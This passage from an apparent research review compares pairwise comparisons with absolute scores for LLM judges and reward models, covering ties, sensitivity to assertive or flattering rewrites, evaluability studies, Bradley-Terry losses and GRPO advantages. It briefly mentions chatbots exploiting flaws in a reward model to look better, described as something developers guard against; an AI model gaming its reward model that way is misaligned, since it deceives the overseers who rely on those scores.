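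In newer tests, most contradictions involved ties rather than cycles. The six judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters* produced no pure cycles once their verdicts from both orders were combined. In the typical contradiction, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable, because two gaps that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Some of these ties also come from how developers combine the two verdicts. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of winning when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, so developers usually record a tie. Wang and colleagues instead add the probabilities, which gives 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so A wins. For GPT-4o, this reduced the share of five-answer sets with a contradiction from 24.33% to 6.01% and raised exact agreement with the human-checked verdicts from 78.67% to 81.51%. The smaller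 change in agreement suggests that much of the drop in contradictions came from having fewer ties rather than from better judgment.

The size of these probabilities isn't always informative. Qian and colleagues had eight small language models compare summaries of news articles. For six of them, reducing each probability to a win or loss made the ranking agree better with human scores, though sometimes only slightly. When the researchers pooled all eight models' judgments, keeping the probabilities gave the better ranking, probably because some of the models' errors averaged out.

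### Was the information missing from the judge?

GPT-5's success on pairs it had scored equally may have come from new information it got by seeing the second answer. The probabilities behind separate scores are a better test of whether judges lose information when they score, because the judge saw only one answer at a time.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o's most probable scores for the two answers tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The mean scores favored the right answer on 72% of these pairs, 22 points better than guessing. This adds $0.17 \times 22$, or 3.7 points, to overall accuracy, which is nearly all of the 4-point gain from using the mean scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs and the means were right on 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 points of its 7.1-point gain. Both judges' score distributions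 therefore contained information about which answer was better that their most probable scores left out.

The same experiment shows how much of comparison's advantage remains once the judge's scores include this information. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The scores come from judges that didn't write out their reasoning. The direct choices use the probabilities from both orders, with or without reasoning, whichever worked better for each judge.

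| Judge | Most probable score | Mean score | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

Direct choice looks better than reported scores for every judge. Against mean scores, it is better only for GPT-4o, where its advantage falls from 6.5 points to 2.5. Much of the apparent benefit of comparing came from avoiding ties in the reported scores. The paper suggests that smaller models aren't capable enough to make good use of a second answer.

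Stronger judges do seem to gain information from comparing answers. In Landesberg's test, averaging five scores removed most of the ties at the top but raised accuracy by only 3 points, whereas GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of tied pairs when it compared them directly. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that the judge had some of the information only when it saw both answers.

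## Do comparisons give irrelevant features more weight?

LLM judges agree more when they compare outputs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges scoring with a rubric disagree about which systems are better, and that adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove the disagreement. When judges compared outputs directly, it almost vanished, and a single judge could reach a reliability of 0.986 out of 1. But judges would agree just as well if they all preferred assertive answers. Critics argue that comparison makes judgments more reliable but less valid, because seeing two outputs side by side draws attention to irrelevant features.

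### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on four open-weight judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. The test started with 400 prompts, each combining a question with three formatting rules, such as writing in bullet points. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed the rules, then rewrote it to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the original and the rewrite should have tied.

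A second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from six chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the same three styles, without changing its facts, and counted how often the rewritten answer won.

| Judge | Ties on matched answers, scores | Ties on matched answers, comparisons | Flipped verdicts, scores | Flipped verdicts, comparisons |
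|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, the rewrite flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on scores. The three styles had similar effects, and the large models were no more resistant than the small ones.

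The tie rates are hard to interpret. Tripathi and colleagues define a tie as two identical scores, but they calculated each score as an average weighted by the judge's probabilities. Two different texts would rarely get exactly the same average. They presumably rounded the averages or ignored small differences, but don't say which. If they rounded to whole numbers, 6.6 and 7.0 would count as a tie.

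The answers may not always have matched in quality either. One prompt in the paper asks about the weather in the Arctic and forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original answer obeys, but the assertive version breaks the rule with the phrase "this is no place for the faint of heart". A judge that gives both answers the same score has missed the error, so a tie isn't always a sign of good judgment, though this is only one example.

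The MT-Bench experiment also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of the flips could have happened because o3-mini made a weak chatbot's answer clearer, though this would affect scores as well as comparisons.

### Why coarse scores look robust

A judge that usually rates two answers as equal will also rarely change its verdict because of a distractor. Suppose a judge's impression of the better answer is 5.3 and its impression of the worse one is 5.0, and an assertive rewrite raises the worse one to 5.4. If the judge compares the answers directly, it picks the better one before the rewrite and the worse one afterward. If it gives whole-number scores, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite, even though assertiveness has the same effect on its impression in both formats.

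Scores do sometimes separate these answers, because one may fall just below a rounding boundary and the other just above it. The table averages over all possible positions between two whole numbers, assuming no random error:

| | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, before the rewrite | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison, after the rewrite | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Scores, before the rewrite | 30% | 70% | 0% |
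| Scores, after the rewrite | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The rewritten answer wins ten times as often in comparisons as with scores. But the better answer initially scored higher only 30% of the time.

This trade-off can also occur within a single format. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B compare answers, with ties allowed. When two differently worded answers met the same requirements, the judge picked a winner 25.8% of the time. A stricter prompt cut this to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter prompt also cut how often the judge chose it from 94% to 50%, because the judge called the remaining pairs ties. On 102 new pairs, the stricter prompt lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 58.8% for this judge and from 87.3% to 79.4% for the newer Qwen3.6-35B.

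Equal scores can hide differences that matter. GPT-5, for example, correctly ordered most of the answers it had scored equally. Some researchers therefore choose comparisons despite the risk from distractors. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) cites Tripathi and colleagues' result but uses comparisons to measure how strongly answers emphasize particular values. The steered answers won 55–65% of comparisons, while the strength of the steering explained less than 3% of the variation in scores from 0 to 10.

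### A fairer measure

The fair question is how much a distractor affects a judge relative to how much quality does. Let $g$ be the quality gap as the judge perceives it, $d$ the boost from the distractor and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the judge's random error. In Thurstone's model, the judge picks the better answer with probability $\Phi(g/\tau)$ when neither answer has the distractor, and $\Phi((g-d)/\tau)$ when the worse one does. If $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the values that $\Phi$ turns into these two probabilities, then

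$$\frac{d}{g} = 1 - \frac{z_1}{z_0}$$

Random error cancels in the ratio $d/g$, so noise doesn't make a judge seem less affected by a distractor. Suppose that adding a distractor to the worse answer lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% in comparisons, and from 70% to 54% with scores. The drop is 30 points for comparisons and 16 for scores, but $d/g$ is about 0.8 for both. The distractor has about the same relative weight in both, and accuracy drops less with scores because they are noisier.

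Neither of the main results from Tripathi and colleagues gives this ratio. The tie rates come from answers that were supposed to be equally good. The flip rates measure how often verdicts changed, not how often they were right.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests this much more directly. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three formatting rules and others that were meant to break one, two or three of them. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B then judged the good answer against each bad one, with and without an assertive rewrite of the bad one. Without the rewrite, the judges usually identified the good answer, whether they compared the answers or scored them. With it, comparisons became much less accurate when the bad answer broke one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

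The scores in this experiment were sensitive to quality but still resistant to the distractor, so rounding alone can't explain the result. The scale's upper limit may partly explain it. An answer that follows every rule should get a 7, and an assertive answer that breaks a rule can't score higher than that. This is an advantage of scores when an answer can fully meet a clear standard. It is less useful for choosing between two good essays, where neither has reached a natural maximum. The experiment tested only one distractor and one kind of quality.

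Another result in the paper suggests that scores were less sensitive to quality on open-ended questions. The researchers ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots with each format, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones more assertive, and ranked the chatbots again. The assertive chatbots rose sharply with comparisons and much less with scores. But with scores, the three lowest-ranked chatbots included GPT-4, generally considered the strongest of the six, so that ranking wasn't a good guide to quality even if it was stable.

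### Answers that only look better

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 319 pairs of answers from the LLMBar-Adversarial test set. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but departs from it. One instruction, for instance, is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists many uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two, it chose the list because the list covered more.

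The researchers also tested judges on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench. On both sets, they averaged the scores each judge could give, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, so rounding wasn't a problem.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
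| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges were more accurate with comparisons than with scores on ordinary pairs, but less accurate with comparisons on adversarial pairs. This reversal is better evidence than the flip rates that comparisons give irrelevant features more weight. If comparing only reduced random error, it should usually help a judge that is already right most of the time. But GPT-4o-mini's scores were right on 78% of the adversarial pairs, and its comparisons on only 68%. Less noise could cause such a drop only if the pairs that misled the judge were mostly ones it found nearly equal. It is more likely that comparing gave the misleading features more weight.

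The study still doesn't give the ratio $d/g$, because it has no version of each adversarial pair without the misleading features. The two sets also contain different kinds of prompts. And the problem nearly disappears with the strongest judge, GPT-4o, which judges only six more of the 319 pairs correctly with scores than with comparisons.

Jeong and colleagues looked at 100 wrong comparisons in which the judge had explained its reasoning. In 64 of them, the judge correctly explained what was wrong with the worse answer but gave the fault too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

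The researchers' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer in writing without seeing the other, then read both assessments and compare the answers. On the adversarial pairs, this raised the accuracy of comparisons from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 77.7% to 80.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points.

To test whether the separation mattered, the researchers also had judges write the same kind of assessments while seeing both answers. GPT-4o-mini then reached only 68.7%, so almost all of its improvement came from assessing the answers separately. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered its accuracy to 63.0%. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 and hardly changed it for the other two judges. PREPAIR requires an extra call for each answer, but a developer can reuse each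 assessment whenever that answer appears in another comparison.

### Newer judges and louder recordings

These text experiments used judges from 2024 or earlier. The most direct evidence on newer models comes from experiments with recorded speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* tested six judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of clips that differed in one respect.

When two clips differed only by 6 decibels in volume, all five LLM judges that could compare clips tended to prefer the louder one. They chose it 57.8% of the time on average, counting a tie as half. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the two clips identical scores but still preferred the louder one when it compared them. Human listeners shared this preference, choosing the louder clip 61.2% of the time.

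The judges seem to prefer elaborate wording more than people do. When two clips had the same meaning, the judges chose the more elaborate one 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for people. Length alone didn't explain this preference, because adding silence to the shorter clip made the judges less likely to choose it. When they scored clips separately, the judges showed no consistent preference for elaborate wording.

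But distractors also affected scores. Four of the five judges that gave separate scores for emotional speech scored the same words from the same speaker differently depending on the emotion. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave happy and angry speech higher scores than neutral speech. The experiments didn't vary quality independently of these features, so they don't show whether comparing outputs increased the features' relative weight or made an existing preference easier to detect.

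Comparisons may therefore still lead judges in 2026 to give irrelevant features more weight, but the size of the effect for text is uncertain. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that it shrinks as judges improve. Tripathi and colleagues found no such trend as judges got larger, but their largest judges were weaker than today's leading models.

### When comparing helps people see what matters

Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people choosing between options focused on superficial features. In other experiments, comparing options made people pay more attention to what mattered.

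Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a used dictionary of music. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw one dictionary and others saw both, and all of them said how much they would pay. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

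| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The $4 price difference between students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance, but the change between the two conditions was highly significant. Hsee explains that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries let students judge the number of entries. In both conditions, students named a price for each dictionary they saw, so the change came from seeing the alternative, not from having to choose.

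Hsee (1998) found a clearer mistake. When each person saw only one set of dinnerware, people valued 24 intact pieces more than the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. A review by Hsee and colleagues describes many other cases in which preferences changed when people saw options together.

People can also get the missing information without a second option. In another of Hsee's experiments from 1996, students said how much they would pay for CD players. One player had less sound distortion, at 0.003%, and the other held more discs. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with better sound. Among students who saw only one, those shown the player that held more discs would pay more. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students would pay more for the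 player with better sound whether they saw one player or both. A good rubric might help a judge in the same way, by showing what counts as a high or low value.

A torn cover is somewhat relevant to a dictionary's value, so it isn't strictly a distractor. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) tested an irrelevant feature, gender. Participants acted as employers and earned money according to how well an employee did on a later task. Men and women did equally well on the tasks, and past performance predicted future performance equally well for both. Participants relied more on gender stereotypes when they evaluated candidates one at a time, and more on individual performance when they evaluated candidates together. Bohnet and colleagues therefore recommend joint evaluation to reduce bias, which is nearly the opposite of what Tripathi and colleagues recommend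 for LLM judges.

Hsee's explanation may reconcile these results. Comparing adds weight to features that are hard to judge alone, whether or not they are relevant. A judge can check a formatting rule without a second answer but can't easily tell how assertive an answer is without one, so comparison would mainly add weight to the tone. For the dictionaries, the important feature was the one that was hard to judge alone. If this is right, comparison should help most when the quality of interest is hard to judge alone and the likely distractors are easy to judge with or without a comparison.

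### Blank answers and bad handwriting

Examiners who compare students' work can also respond to the wrong features. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) had ten experienced examiners rank physical education exam scripts in packs of four. Forty volunteers copied out scripts, usually in two versions that differed in only one feature. None of the changes should have raised a script's mark. The researchers converted the effect of each change on the scripts' ranking into approximate marks out of 60.

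| Change to the script | Effect in marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Blank spaces instead of some wrong answers | −5.2 | 0.026 |
| Handwriting that is easier to read | +4.65 | 0.054 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.25 | 0.44 |
| Fewer crossings-out and insertions | +0.95 | 0.78 |

Wrong answers and blanks both earn zero under the mark scheme, but examiners ranked scripts with blanks lower. With only ten scripts for each feature and four features tested, the p-value of 0.026 is fairly weak evidence. Tom Bramley's earlier experiment on chemistry scripts found an effect of about two marks in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The new scripts were also extreme cases, with six to fourteen blanks or very hard-to-read handwriting.

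The results don't show that comparing caused the effects, because no examiners in the experiment marked the scripts individually. Chambers and Cunningham cite studies in which handwriting didn't affect trained examiners' marks, but those examiners were also following a detailed mark scheme, while the examiners in this experiment judged each script as a whole. One of them said that handwriting was more likely to affect them when they read a whole paper than when they marked every student's answer to the same question. A mark scheme may protect examiners from irrelevant features by making them judge one answer at a time, which they could also do when comparing scripts.

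## Do comparisons train better reward models?

Developers rarely have enough human judgments to train a chatbot on them directly, so they train a reward model on those judgments and use it to judge other answers. Most reward models score one answer at a time, even if they were trained only on comparisons. Developers can therefore choose the format of the human judgments separately from the format of the reward model's.

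### How comparisons turn into scores

Let $r(x, A)$ be the reward that the model gives to answer $A$ for prompt $x$. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability $p = \sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the person chose $A$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Training adjusts the model to make this loss smaller. The slopes of the loss show how hard it pushes on each reward:

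$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,A)} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,B)} = 1-p$$

Suppose the model currently gives $A$ a reward of 1.0 and $B$ a reward of 1.5, but the person chose $A$. Then $p$ is 0.378 and the loss is 0.974. The push on each reward is 0.622, so with a step size of 0.1, $A$'s reward rises to 1.062 and $B$'s falls to 1.438. The loss drops to 0.898. If $A$'s reward had already been three points higher than $B$'s, the push would have been only 0.047. In practice, each step changes the network's weights rather than the two rewards directly, so the rewards of similar answers change too.

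Like the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it doesn't set a zero point for each prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt, such as 100 for one prompt and −7 for another, doesn't change the loss on any comparison within a prompt. A model that learns from scores usually minimizes the squared error $(r(x,A) - s_A)^2$ instead, where $s_A$ is the score, so it has to learn how good the answers to each prompt are overall as well as which one is best.

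### Tests with simulated judges

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They asked for comparisons mainly because they had found people's comparisons more consistent than their scores. But they used a computer program in place of the human judge when they tested how the choice between comparisons and scores affects training.

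The program had access to the true reward in each clip. In one condition it reported which clip had the larger total reward, and in the other it reported each clip's total, which the reward model learned to predict by minimizing squared error. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, although a total contains more information than a choice. On the Atari games, the two formats often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

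Christiano and colleagues think comparisons helped on the robot tasks because the rewards vary greatly in size. Suppose four clips have totals of 1, 2, 100 and 110. Predicting 99 instead of 110 adds 121 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the first two clips adds only 2. Training a network to minimize squared error will therefore mainly reduce its errors on the large totals. In the Atari games, the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem.

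The program never made a mistake, so the experiment shows that comparisons can be easier for a network to fit. It doesn't show that people are more reliable when they compare. Putting the scores on a limited scale might also have solved the problem.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with ratings limited to a scale of 1 to 10. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly robot control and driving. Comparisons had no general advantage, and other kinds of feedback matched or beat them, even though the researchers had left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. Descriptions, which assign a value to a cluster of similar situations, usually worked best. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

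Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent trained on that model performed. Most tests of reward models for chatbots measure only whether the model picks the better answer, so a reward model that scores slightly higher than another may not produce a better chatbot.

### How comparisons became standard for language models

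Two studies at OpenAI made comparisons the usual way to train language models on human judgments, but neither tested whether scores would have worked as well.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post. Then they marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred. The researchers published almost 65,000 of these comparisons.

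*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers collected judgments faster by having labelers rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by using all the comparisons from a ranking in the same training step. This also saved computation, because for a ranking of nine answers the model processed each answer once rather than eight times.

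| Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Summaries: labelers with each other | 72% |
| Summaries: labelers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Summaries: researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Instructions: labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Instructions: other labelers | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

For summaries, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs with the least proficient labelers to about 85% on the easiest pairs with the best ones. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgment per pair so they could cover more pairs.

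Disagreement between labelers limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If a share $q$ of labelers prefers the more popular answer in a pair, two random labelers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. When $q$ is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means that $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect model would match a single labeler's choice 84% of the time. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match 72.6% of choices. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched 72.4% of choices by labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labelers. They may therefore have had little room to improve.

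Both teams also had labelers score answers from 1 to 7, but used the scores to evaluate finished models. The best model's summaries got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for summaries written by Reddit users. The papers give no agreement rates for these scores that could be measured against the rates for comparisons.

### Training on both formats

Bansal and colleagues, in whose experiment scores and choices disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Each model then picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much the picks raised the win rate compared with answers chosen at random.

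| Reward model learned from | Gain when people compared | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each test format favors the reward model trained on that format. The evidence is much weaker for scores than for choices, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts could easily be chance. The researchers found a similar pattern when GPT-3.5 did the judging. A developer who both trains and tests on comparisons may therefore overestimate their benefit.

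The comparisons also cost more, at \$600 for 46,500, while the 24,600 scores cost \$150. Training discarded ties, which made up nearly half the comparisons, so both models learned from roughly the same number of judgments.

In a smaller test, judges scored two answers side by side. On 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different verdict from scores given separately, even though the judges used the same scale both times. Separate scores and direct choices disagreed about as often. Some of the disagreement between the two sets of scores is probably ordinary variation in repeated scoring.

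Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a more closely matched test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators saw two answers to each prompt, scored both on a five-point scale, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B on either the scores or the choices and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy |
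|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Choices, with a larger required gap for stronger preferences | 91.5% |
| Choices, with more weight on stronger preferences | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the usual loss by the strength $m$ of the preference, from 1 to 3:

$$L = -m \ln \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

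A "much better" judgment therefore pushes the two rewards apart three times as hard as a "slightly better" one. With this weighting, models trained on choices did about as well as models trained on scores, since a 0.3-point difference is negligible on a test of roughly 3,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the judgments.

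Combining comparisons and scores worked best, perhaps because the comparisons added information when scores were tied. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

This is a good test of how to use scores and choices, but the scores were comparative judgments too, because annotators saw both answers when they scored. Scoring each answer separately might have given worse data. The researchers also filtered the choices strictly, discarding 10% of the pairs because annotators disagreed too much and another 22% because their average preference was close to zero. This raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878, so the final figure is weak evidence of how reliably people compare answers.

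The two kinds of reward model also differ in how usable their rewards are. Rewards from the score-trained model mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Rewards from a version of the best model in the table ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and made sense only relative to those for other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the score-trained model for filtering training data with a fixed cut-off.

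### Fitting the differences between scores

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, removed the question of how people judge by giving two methods exactly the same scores. One method fits each score. The other fits the difference between every two scores for the same prompt. The researchers assume that an answer's true reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the score that depends on the answer, and $b$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the model can't represent $b$ accurately, fitting the scores can distort its estimate of $f$. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes $b$ before fitting.

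Nobody needs to compare answers to get this benefit. If $e_j$ is the model's error on answer $j$ and $\bar{e}$ is its average error over the $n$ answers to that prompt, then

$$\sum_{j<k} (e_j - e_k)^2 = n \sum_{j} (e_j - \bar{e})^2$$

If the errors are 1, 2 and 6, the squared differences between pairs add up to $1 + 16 + 25 = 42$, and three times the sum of squared deviations from the average error is $3 \times (4 + 1 + 9) = 42$. Fitting every difference is therefore the same as fitting the scores after subtracting each prompt's average error, much as subtracting a rater's average score removes the rater's leniency.

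For their main experiment, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They trained simple linear models on 800 of the prompts and used them to choose answers to the other 200. They measured regret, the reward lost by not picking the best answer. With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three sets of scores. With 512 answers, it lowered regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

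Human data sets rarely include that many answers per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had at most nine, and Wang and colleagues had two. The linear models also used a fixed numerical summary of each answer, so they could learn less about the prompts than a full reward model can. The advantage might be smaller for a network that learns $b$ well.

Fitting differences gave higher regret than fitting the scores in every trial of a simulation where $b$ was zero and answers to the same prompt rarely differed in true value. Most differences within a prompt were just noise, but the scores still showed which kinds of answer did well across prompts. As $b$ increased, fitting differences became the better method.

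Comparing answers to different prompts can recover some of this information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models learned more from these comparisons than from comparisons of answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. It also replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with ordinary classifiers that predict whether an answer won or lost, and these generally did better on two standard data sets. However, the judgments came from an existing reward model, and people might find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax law.

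### Reward models that read two answers

A reward model can also take both answers as input and predict the winner directly. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared this design with separate scoring on images of vehicles from generated driving scenes. Both models learned from preferences and used the same image-recognition network. The model given both images together picked the preferred one 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the model that scored them separately.

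Wang and colleagues found the opposite with text. When they trained Llama-3.1-70B to read two answers and name the better one, it reached 90.0% on RewardBench, below every model in their experiment that scored answers separately. Training it to write out people's reasons as well lowered this to 88.1%. They suspect that choosing between two texts is harder to learn, and they had fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

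Newer judges learn by trial and error to reason before they answer. *J1* (2025) trains one such judge to compare two answers and another to score a single answer. The comparing judge earns a reward for consistently picking the better answer, whichever comes first. The scoring judge learns only from pairs, without correct scores. It scores each answer separately and earns a reward when the better one gets the higher score, so it learns to make absolute judgments from comparative data.

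Some developers use both designs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, describes two reward models trained on the same preferences, one that scores single answers and one that compares answers. The first guides the chatbot's training, and the developers use both to evaluate it. The second makes it harder for the chatbot to look better just by exploiting flaws in the first.

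### Scores within a group

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of $n$ answers, and a judge gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

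Subtracting the mean already turns absolute scores into comparisons, because

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_i - r_j)$$

An answer's advantage depends on its average lead over the group, so any leniency the judge shows toward all answers to the prompt cancels out. So does the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ in a reward model that learned from comparisons. Dividing by $s$ also removes differences between prompts in the spread of the judge's scores.

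Wang and colleagues used a related method that takes each answer's reward and subtracts the mean reward of the other three answers in its group of four. With the same reward model, this method raised a chatbot's score on the Arena Hard benchmark from 55.7 to 85.0, while an older algorithm, which trains a separate network to predict the expected reward, reached 58.6. The algorithms differ in other ways, but the result shows that a reward model without a meaningful zero can still be very useful in training.

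Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify differences that don't matter. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in models that generate images and calls it an "illusory advantage". If four images get scores of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Training then updates the model just as strongly when the scores are nearly equal as when they are far apart.

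The remedy in *Pref-GRPO* is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. *ArenaRL* (2026) does the same for AI agents that work on open-ended tasks, and calculates the win rate from a tournament:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{number of rivals that } i \text{ beats}}{n-1}$$

Win rates don't remove the magnification on their own. If the judge always picks a winner and puts the four images in a consistent order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives the same four advantages again. The judge has to declare ties for nearly identical images, or the algorithm has to stop dividing by $s$.

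What win rates do change is the effect of one very high score. Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.95, and direct comparisons put them in the same order:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.63 | −1.34 |
| 0.51 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

If the last answer really is far better, the scores give a more useful signal, because they push down all three weak answers. Win rates reward the third answer for beating two others by almost nothing. But if the 0.95 comes from a flaw in the reward model, win rates limit its effect. *Pref-GRPO* reports that one scoring model had such a flaw, which encouraged oversaturated images. Win rates would still reward those images if the comparing judge also preferred them.

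A direct comparison also differs from subtracting scores because the judge sees both answers together. It may notice differences that separate scores miss, including differences between answers that get the same score, but it may also give more weight to a confident tone. Subtracting a group's mean can't restore information the scores never contained. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

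### The cost of a tournament

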